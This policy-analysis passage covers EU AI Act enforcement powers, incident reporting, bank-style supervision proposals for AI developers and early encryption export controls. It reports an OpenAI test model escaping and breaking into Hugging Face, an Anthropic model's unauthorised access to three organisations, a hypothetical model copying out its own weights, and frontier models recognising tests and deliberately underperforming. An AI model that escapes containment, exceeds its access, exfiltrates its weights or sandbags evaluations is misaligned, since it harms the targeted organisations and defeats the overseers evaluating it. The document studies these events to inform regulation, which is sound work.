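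Every developer of a general-purpose model must produce some paperwork, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and intrusion. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the paperwork but from none of these four duties. No developer needs a licence or official approval to release a model.

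### From an alert to a recall

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, using the powers set out in Articles 90 to 93. Under *Article 90*, in the European Commission's official text, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the stricter tier. A simple majority of the panel must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel cannot inspect a developer itself, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a third of the panel's members can authorise a request for the Commission to obtain information.

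The European Commission lists 60 panel members, who serve renewable 24-month terms. Most are academics, but the panel also includes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, two of the groups that test frontier models for developers, and Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Membership gives some outside evaluators a formal way to raise an alarm, though each member has signed a declaration of confidentiality.

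Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The developer must answer, and risks a fine if its answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading. Unlike a plaintiff in an American court, the Commission does not have to show that anyone has suffered an injury.

The AI Office can test a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 92* of the Act allows it to appoint independent experts and to request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this access may extend to the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may include every level of access that the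 developer gives its own employees.

The last of these matters most to an evaluator. If a developer's staff can use a version without refusal training, the Commission can request it too and check whether refusals hide a dangerous ability. The regulation also lets the Commission make the developer stop logging the Commission's access where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Otherwise, the developer might read the test questions and train the model to pass them. The American authorities that Bullock and colleagues surveyed included no direct power to test a model.

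Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a developer comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. A developer that refuses a request faces a fine. In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before completing a full investigation, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law.

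The Act defines the recall of an AI system to include disabling its use. This definition suits software, unlike American recall law, which is written in terms of "articles". Neither kind of recall reaches copies of published weights.

### Fines and secrecy

WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine for a model developer as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion. Some news reports give 7%, which is the Act's maximum for practices it bans outright. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which the implementing regulation limits to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

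The public will see little of the evidence. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, explicitly including source code. Independent experts have the same duty and are also bound by the professional secrecy that EU treaty law imposes on officials. The Commission can disclose material that a company claims is confidential if it finds the claim unjustified or sees an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first give the company a week to object. A researcher who tests a model for the Commission therefore has unusually good access but very little freedom to publish, much like an expert witness in an American lawsuit.

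There may also be too few experts who qualify as independent. In judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contract with this or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but the groups with the most practice at testing frontier models got it by working with frontier developers. The regulation doesn't forbid such contracts, so the Commission could still appoint one of these groups, and the developer could then submit objections.

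### The first months of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before the 2025 date into compliance. The Commission could not investigate or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now use all the powers in Articles 91 to 93.

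The AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, changed parts of the Act but not the wording of Articles 91 to 93. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package delayed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products. It also added a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

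In January 2026, before its new powers took effect, the Commission opened an investigation into X over manipulated sexual images from the company's Grok tool. It used a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Because X was a platform that also hosted an AI tool, the Commission could choose the legal category in which it already had powers.

The European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. Even so, it sent its first formal requests for information within weeks, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Reuters report published by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), says that the requests went to more than 30 companies,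 some of them Chinese, and that a second round asked about transparency and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in a speech quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Developers therefore have to tell a regulator how they use outside evaluators, even if the answers stay confidential.

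A more specific inquiry followed into the July escape at OpenAI, in which Hugging Face was the target, and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since.

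On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a measure under Article 93, so nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights. The AI Office may also lack the staff to make many such demands. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

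### Models still in the laboratory

The two companies have a possible defence. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before it reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work. Lawyers whom Constantin cites say the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reaches a similar view because the Act's duties fall on a "provider", defined as someone who places a model on the market, and OpenAI's runaway model was in internal testing with no plan for release.

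Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle, and the text supports this in several places. Article 55 requires developers to address risks from a model's development as well as its use, and under a recital, they are expected to evaluate a model before its first release. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything from the start of the main training run onwards as part of one model's life, so a test version of a model that later goes on sale would probably be covered. But all of this assumes that the model eventually goes on sale. If the developer only ever uses it internally, the lawyers' argument seems stronger.

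The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but this exception does not appear to cover the agents' break-ins at other companies, even though the agents were operating on the internet. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data, and nobody intended the break-ins.

The Commission may be able to get its questions answered without winning this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe and must meet security and risk management obligations for those. Article 91 lets the Commission request any information necessary to judge whether they comply, and a company's failure to contain one model is good evidence about how it handles the rest. The questions about changed safety practices fit this reading well. A fine for the escape itself, or an order to stop using a model that the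 company has never sold, would be much harder to defend in court.

The Act gives no outside evaluator the right to see a model before release, even though warning signs can appear by then. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let the training continue. An outside evaluator with a right to see the model at that point might have objected.

A separate exclusion covers models built solely for scientific research. It lets universities train a deliberately deceptive model for study without taking on a manufacturer's duties, although it doesn't help them study anyone else's model. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from the largest platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for models.

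The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The exclusion covers systems, not models, so a general model stays under the Act even if its developer also sells it to an army. Suppose a company adapts its public model for a defence ministry, and the adapted version proves very good at sabotaging power stations. The AI Office could still examine the public model but would have no power over the military system. Outsiders would hear about the ministry's tests only if its secrecy rules allowed it, so a civilian evaluator might spend weeks looking for an ability that another part of the same government had already found.

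### What the Code of Practice asks for

The requirement that developers give independent evaluators access comes from the Code of Practice, not the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, but those that don't sign must show it some other way. Meta refused to sign, but the Commission says that most of the relevant developers have, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

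Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release, and to give them adequate access, information and time. The evaluators must know the subject, have tested models before and be able to keep the material secure.

The Code allows two exceptions to external testing. A developer can skip it for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. It can also skip it if it has looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception is reasonable for a minor update, since repeating every test would waste the time of the few evaluators available. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and has an interest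 in finding that its new model is no more dangerous than the old one.

The Code is more specific about access after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers), and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. The exception for similarly safe models also applies.

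The Code also bars developers from retaliating against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided that the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data and not endangering the public. A developer's disclosure procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional circumstances, such as when publishing the finding would itself increase the risk. These terms are better than those in most private contracts and those the Commission's own experts get. However, the developer still chooses the evaluators, and the Code gives researchers it rejects no right of appeal.

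### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act's incident-reporting duty includes informing the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China required such reporting for general-purpose AI.

According to DLA Piper (2025), the AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

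Whether the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported depends on these words. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it had to. Herbosch (who sits on the scientific panel) and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think OpenAI had to report it but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Nobody died, and a website that recovers has not suffered an irreversible disruption, even if it counts as critical infrastructure. The best argument for a duty to report may rest on fundamental rights, because the break-in could have infringed data protection law if an agent accessed people's personal data. But the duty to tell the AI Office about an escaped model would then depend on which files the model happened to open.

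The definition excludes near misses, which is a bigger problem. Suppose an engineer stops a model just before it copies its own weights to an outside server. No harm follows, so the event doesn't meet the definition, yet safety researchers would learn more from it than from many actual injuries. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason.

The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including one in which a model copies its own weights out. This duty applies even if the breach killed no one. However, the Code doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it, and a model that never reaches the market raises the same difficulty under the Code as under the Act. The Commission can also use Article 91 to ask about near misses, as it did when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for every breach of containment. But it knew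 what to ask only because both incidents were already public, whereas mandatory reporting is meant to tell the regulator about incidents it hasn't heard of.

DLA Piper, by contrast, describes broad industry criticism that the terms are vague or undefined, which makes it hard to build a reporting procedure around them. A wider definition might flood a small office with trivial reports. A short list of specific events, such as a model's escape from a test environment, would seem to answer both complaints, because engineers can tell whether one has happened without legal advice on what "serious" means.

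### A threshold from 2024

Very few models exceeded the threshold of 10^25 operations when legislators agreed on it in December 2023. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it. The presumption will cover more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, much as the American limit on supercomputers came to cover ordinary machines. Missing a small but capable model such as o1-mini is a more dangerous error than including these models.

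The Act handles both errors better than a threshold alone would, because developers can challenge the presumption and the Commission can designate a small model after an alert from the scientific panel. Even the companion chatbots that Boine describes come under the Act's separate ban on AI that manipulates people into significant harm.

These corrections all take work and require someone to notice the model first. Developers must notify the Commission about models above the threshold, but not about those below it, however capable they are. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to block. This is much faster than amending the law, but developers now release new models within three months.

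## Proposals to supervise AI developers as banks are supervised

Most of the AI Act's duties depend on a model reaching the market, but bank supervision applies to a company continuously. Government examiners work inside the largest American banks, and the Federal Reserve runs a yearly test that helps set how much capital each bank must hold. Ball and Ramakrishnan had this kind of oversight in mind when they proposed regulating developers as companies. Two later proposals borrow particular tools. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would put federal examiners inside AI companies, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) would make developers hold safety "buffers" in place of capital.

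### What regulators built after 2008

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed huge amounts of other firms' mortgage debt. The Federal Reserve had supervised neither company. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and an international committee of regulators wrote Basel III, standards that each country's supervisors put into effect.

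Under Dodd-Frank, banks with at least $250 billion in assets automatically face stricter rules. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can vote to designate other financial companies for supervision by the Federal Reserve if their failure could threaten the country's financial stability.

Regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks, and some of these examiners work in the bank's own offices. They read internal reports, question managers and send the board written findings of problems the bank must fix. If the bank doesn't fix them, the regulator can issue a formal order. Regulators had resident examiners before the 2008 crisis, and enlarged and reorganised the teams after it.

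Capital is what remains of a bank's assets after subtracting its debts. A bank with $100 of assets and $90 of debts can lose $10 and still repay everyone. Regulators require capital of at least 4.5% of "risk-weighted" assets, a measure that counts an ordinary corporate loan in full and a US government bond at zero. Large banks must hold extra buffers above that minimum. A bank that dips into its buffers automatically faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

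Large banks must also write "living wills", plans for failing in an orderly way. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five big banks, including JPMorgan Chase, and gave them less than six months to fix the defects.

### A stress test, worked through

A stress test has a scenario, a model that turns the scenario into losses, and a ratio to compare the result with. The Federal Reserve's 2025 round is the most recent to set capital requirements, because in February 2026 the Fed decided to leave them unchanged until 2027 while it reconsidered its methods. The 2025 scenario was a severe recession in which unemployment rose by 5.9 percentage points to 10%, house prices fell by a third and commercial property prices fell by 30%.

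The Federal Reserve ran this scenario through its models for 22 banks and projected losses of about $550 billion, including $158 billion from credit cards. The banks began with $13.40 of capital for every $100 of risk-weighted assets. At the worst point they would still have $11.60, well above the $4.50 minimum, because income earned during the recession would absorb much of the loss.

The result then determines part of each bank's capital requirement. A bank's stress buffer equals the fall in its own ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. If a bank's ratio falls by 1.8 points, like the group's, and its planned dividends equal 0.9% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 2.7%. It must then hold 7.2% in all, before any surcharge for being one of the world's most important banks.

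For an AI developer, the scenario would be the easiest part to replace. An examiner could suppose that someone steals a model's weights, or that one jailbreak works on every leading model in the same week. Scenarios can still miss the danger that matters. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds, while the Federal Reserve's most recent severe scenario had assumed very low rates. (The bank was also too new to the large-bank rules to have taken the test.)

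The loss model is much harder to replace. The Federal Reserve has decades of data on what happens to credit card debt when people lose their jobs. Nobody has comparable data on how many hospitals go offline when a jailbreak spreads, and the number would depend on how attackers adapt to defences.

AI supervision may have no equivalent of the capital ratio. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss, whether the cause is bad mortgages or a dishonest trader, but each safeguard on an AI model addresses only particular risks. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing to stop a thief from copying the model's weights, so there is no obvious way to combine safeguards into a single measure of reserves. A developer could hold capital to help compensate victims, but the money would not end an epidemic.

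The industry's own plans have a similar gap. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) found that some of the blueprint's key requirements rely on evaluation methods and risk metrics that do not yet exist.

A narrower test looks feasible today. A supervisor could give a hired team one engineer's password, tell it to try to copy a model's weights, and count the hours before anyone noticed. This would measure a defence without estimating the harm to society if that defence failed, but it would not measure whether the model itself behaves well.

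Supervisors would also have to decide how much of a test to reveal. The Federal Reserve long kept the details of its stress-test models secret, and banking groups sued over this in December 2024. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the models and take comments on them. Michael Barr, one of its governors, voted against the proposal because he thought banks would game a test they could see in advance. AI developers could do the same. The AI models themselves may add a problem that bank assets such as mortgages do not, since some frontier models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

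### The 85% rule

The Financial Stability Oversight Council could not designate a typical AI developer, however dangerous the council thought it was. Dodd-Frank allows it to designate only companies "predominantly engaged in financial activities", which means that at least 85% of a company's revenue or assets must be financial. A company that sold models almost entirely to banks might conceivably qualify, because some data processing for banks counts as a financial activity, but one that also sells to programmers, hospitals and schoolchildren would not.

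The council has had trouble even with companies that plainly qualify. It designated AIG, Prudential, MetLife and the finance arm of General Electric in 2013 and 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company. By 2018 the council had lifted the other three designations. It made designation easier again in 2023 and, as Mehta notes, proposed in 2026 to undo part of that change.

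Congress could write a test for AI developers, but it is not moving towards regulating them under financial law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before each release of an advanced model.

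### Through the banks' suppliers

Financial regulators have some authority over technology companies that serve banks. An AI developer can come under that authority by selling to a bank, whatever else its business includes.

The oldest of these laws is the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When an American bank hires an outside company for certain services, the bank's regulator can examine that work as if the bank had done it itself. These services include posting deposits, preparing statements, and other clerical, accounting, statistical "or similar functions". A model that summarises loan files for a bank arguably performs such a function. A related rule requires suppliers to tell their bank customers promptly about a computer-security incident that seriously disrupts a covered service for four hours or more.

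This is much narrower than general supervision of a developer. Examiners may review the service provided to the bank, but they have no clear right to inspect the training of the next model. Many banks also get their models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, so the developer may not be the direct supplier. Suppliers can also restrict what examiners see. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia, where the company let them read certain documents on its own laptops and take nothing away. Regulators send their reports on suppliers to the banks that use those suppliers but do not publish the reports, so an outsider would have difficulty finding out whether regulators had examined an AI developer under the Act.

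Britain's regime for "critical third parties" is a better fit. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The supplier need not be a financial company. The Bank of England and two other regulators can then demand information, commission expert reports and give directions. The supplier must report serious incidents and regularly test whether it could keep its services going through a severe disruption. This is about as close as existing law comes to a stress test for a technology company. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

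The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025 and has gone further in practice. That November, the EU's financial regulators named the first 19 critical technology suppliers. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google develops frontier models, but the law covers it as a seller of cloud services. Regulators can inspect a listed supplier and, if it refuses to cooperate, fine it daily up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. Their safety recommendations do not bind the supplier, but if it ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it.

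All three laws protect the supply of a service to banks. If a developer served every bank in Europe well but one of its unreleased models hacked a company elsewhere, the banks' regulators would have little to examine.

The same limit was visible in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the danger. As bank regulators, they could press the banks with some force to repair their systems, but they had no comparable authority over Anthropic. The company itself had chosen which organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, could use Mythos early to look for flaws. Executive Order 14409 later gave the Treasury a role of its own.

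In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for waiting to see what AI would do. It wanted stress tests based on AI-related shocks, and it wanted the Treasury to designate the most important AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year. The tests would assess whether banks could survive a failure of AI, which is easier to judge than whether an AI developer is safe because the loss would appear on a bank's balance sheet.

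### Examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is a short, three-part document that focuses on developers rather than their suppliers. It names no author or organisation, though it reads like a politician's plan. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, linked to it in a newsletter on November 17, 2026.

The first is a common hazard scale. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

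The scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it contains, which engineers can measure, and how far the harm from a release could spread, which they can calculate. The document does not suggest an equivalent for AI. The agencies would have to agree on one before they could place any model on the scale, and they would have only six months to do both.

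The second part would embed a team of federal examiners in each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and would check during development whether each model's safeguards matched its hazard level and protected it from theft. The document cites the supervision of large banks and nuclear power plants as precedents. It also notes that the Pentagon stations staff in contractors' factories rather than waiting for weapons to fail. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

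That boundary might break down quickly. If an examiner finds that a model's safeguards are too weak for its hazard level, the obvious remedy is to postpone the release, which is a major business decision. Under the framework, examiners would "identify and address" risks, but it doesn't specify whether they could order a delay.

The third part concerns AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Developers would have to document the risks, allow independent testing before deployment and tell the government about known dangers and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could face civil liability for the resulting harm. According to the document, legal protections written for makers of conventional weapons may now shield AI companies from such claims.

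The framework takes a tool from banking but justifies it on national security grounds. An official can want resident examiners without believing that a developer is like a bank. The category would matter later, when someone had to decide whether an examiner's findings were confidential supervisory information or classified information.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a Washington advocacy group, also proposes that the federal government set binding standards and send its own examiners to check every developer against them. A report commissioned by California's governor recommends independent monitors inside AI companies and a power to order emergency shutdowns. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January.

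### Mehta's two layers

Mehta is interested in risks that companies share, which an examiner in a single company could easily miss. Before 2008, many banks had made similar bets on mortgages, and each bank's bets might have looked manageable alone. AI developers also depend on many of the same cloud providers, training data and evaluation suites. If one jailbreak defeats two companies' models in the same month, each company might not know that the other was affected.

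The proposal covers models that developers use internally. These are often the most capable models, and product law barely applies to them. The proposal would begin as a voluntary pilot, with legislation later.

The first layer is a reporting system. "Finders", including company staff, government testers and independent researchers with a secure channel, would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, thefts and hidden backdoors. A government coordinator would sort the reports by severity and pass them to working groups of "defenders" against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would agree in advance on responses, such as cutting a system off from the network. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and that CAISI, the department's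 testing body, do the technical work, but acknowledges that neither has a mandate to require such reports.

The second layer sets the buffers, using three scores. The first is *effective compute-at-risk*, which estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computation used to train the model. A is its autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, and R is its reach relative to the most widely deployed one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model took 10^26 operations to train and has an autonomy of 0.8. In a closed test with a reach of 0.01, it scores 8 × 10^23. If the company then connects it to half as many users and systems as the most widely deployed system, its reach becomes 0.5 and its score rises fiftyfold, to 4 × 10^25, although nobody has changed the model. A minimum value for R would keep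 a powerful model in a sandbox from counting as harmless.

The second score, *cumulative red-team hours*, counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model. It multiplies each tester's hours by one factor for independence and another for access. As placeholders, Mehta sets the access factor at 1.0 for full access to the model's weights and 0.2 for ordinary use through an API. A thousand hours by a fully independent team would count as 1,000 with full access to the weights and 200 through an API. Researchers may find this the most attractive idea in the paper, because a developer could reduce its burden by giving outsiders better access.

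The third score, *alignment robustness*, measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and uses its tools with restraint when testers pressure it. Consistency in a test is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when it detects no sign of testing.

A model with high compute-at-risk, little testing or low robustness would need larger buffers, which here means operational controls such as network isolation, limits on tools, slower deployment and more independent audits. The most important developers would be in a special tier with stricter requirements. Buffers would also grow when the industry's capabilities were rising fast and shrink when progress slowed, much as Basel III lets regulators demand more capital during a credit boom.

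The first score does not fully capture progress, because A compares each model with the most autonomous one in the industry. The leader always scores 1, however autonomous it becomes. When a more autonomous rival appears, an older model's score falls even though the model is as dangerous as before. The industry's total would therefore reflect growth in computation but miss much of the growth in autonomy. Mehta would supplement the score with results on standard agent tasks and a record of models crossing agreed danger thresholds, and these may end up providing most of the useful information.

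Companies would also have a strong incentive to game the scores. Banks gamed risk weights by choosing favourable assumptions in their own models, so Basel regulators set a floor on a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets, at 72.5% of the figure the standard method gives. Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's figure and the standard one, and audits with penalties.

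The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments. Mehta suggests testing it in exercises, such as simulating an insider's theft of a model and timing the response. Mehta also acknowledges where the comparison with banks fails. AI capability has no balance sheet to audit, and no market continuously prices a developer's risk. A central bank can lend without much limit in a banking crisis, but no one has a comparable remedy for a model that has spread out of control. Mehta also raises the objection that ratios and tiers could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are. The paper's reply is that the scores are estimates for the pilot to test, which is a fair answer for a pilot but would not be enough for a law.

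### What the examiners may tell anyone

American banks and their examiners can share a great deal with each other because the information stays confidential. Examination reports, ratings and the letters that go with them are confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the regulator. A bank can't disclose its own rating to customers, journalists or the public, and freedom-of-information law exempts examination reports. In 2016 the Federal Reserve fined Goldman Sachs $36.3 million because its staff had used confidential supervisory information in pitches to clients.

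The usual defence of keeping bank examinations secret is that managers are franker with an examiner who can't publish, and that news of a bad rating could start a run on a bank that would otherwise have survived. The second reason hardly applies to AI, because a chatbot doesn't become more dangerous when customers leave it after a poor safety report. A weakness that attackers could use is a different reason for secrecy, but only until the company has fixed it, and examiners' findings about banks usually stay secret for far longer than that.

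Stress tests are the main exception to confidentiality in bank supervision. Dodd-Frank requires the Federal Reserve to publish a summary of the results, which it does for each bank. Outsiders can see how far Goldman Sachs's capital would fall in a recession, but not what its examiners think of its managers. An AI law could similarly make each developer's test scores public and keep the examiners' letters private. Mehta proposes that developers publish their computing use, safety results and number of incidents, as Basel III requires banks to publish standard figures on their risks.

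An independent researcher's access would depend largely on who owned a document. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, papers that a bank prepares for its own business do not become secret just because an examiner has read them. If an AI law adopted that rule, a developer could still give METR its internal evaluations, but it could not tell METR that federal examiners had found those evaluations inadequate. A researcher hired by the examiners would probably be as restricted as the European Commission's experts. The November framework gives examiners full access but does not specify who may read their findings.

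### Examiners who see and do not act

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The public learned of the findings seven weeks later from the Federal Reserve's own review, which concluded that supervisors had seen serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Continuous inspection had identified the problems but did little to prevent the failure.

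Examiners can also become too close to the companies they watch. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the New York Fed fired her in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But in the recordings, which journalists published in 2014, her colleagues sound reluctant to confront Goldman.

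The pull would probably be stronger at an AI company, which can offer a good examiner several times a government salary. Mehta suggests a waiting period before officials can join a developer, and public records of private meetings. ARI would start with government examiners and let accredited private ones help only once a market exists that can resist capture. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the July text of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. Trahan has since revised the text.

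Private watchdogs already have a version of this problem. In a November 2026 remark quoted in Hashim and colleagues' briefing that month, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote that many safety groups had privately agreed with a statement attacking Anthropic but felt they couldn't sign it without risking relationships or future funding. Hendrycks had signed the statement himself and did not name the groups, so this is one critic's account. It is still a reason to want some examiners whose salaries don't depend on the industry's goodwill.

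Government pay brings a different danger, which Mehta calls "coordinator abuse". Officials with full access to every leading model could use safety reports to spy on companies' abilities or punish a developer that had fallen out of favour. Mehta proposes legal limits on what officials could do with the reports, a right for companies to challenge decisions in court, and an expiry date for the whole system unless Congress renews it.

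Even so, the case for on-site examiners is strong. An examiner at OpenAI in May, two months before the agents' escape, could at least have questioned the decision to continue training. A recall, lawsuit or request for documents would have come too late. The examiner's influence beyond that would have depended on the missing measures. Since 1991 American law has set capital ratios at which regulators must restrict a weak bank, and if its capital falls to 2% of its assets they generally have to close it within 90 days. They don't have to persuade the bank's managers first. Without an agreed number to point to, an AI examiner would have only an opinion to offer a company that wanted to release its model that week.

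## Earlier export controls on encryption and hacking tools

An export official can refuse a licence, and so has more leverage than an AI examiner who can only give an opinion. Governments have twice put software on export control lists and found that they had restricted security researchers as well as the intended targets. Both disputes are over, so we can compare what researchers feared with what happened.

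### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the State Department still listed encryption software as a munition, because officials feared that its spread would let foreign targets hide their communications from American intelligence.

US export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, mathematical routines whose output is hard to trace back to the input. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought the distinction absurd and wrote Snuffle, a program less than four printed pages long that showed how to turn a hash function into a cipher. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish his work. The department replied that he needed a licence even for his academic paper, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Ninth Circuit, 1999).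 It dropped that requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he had sued. Meanwhile the FBI was investigating Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, for exporting munitions without a licence.

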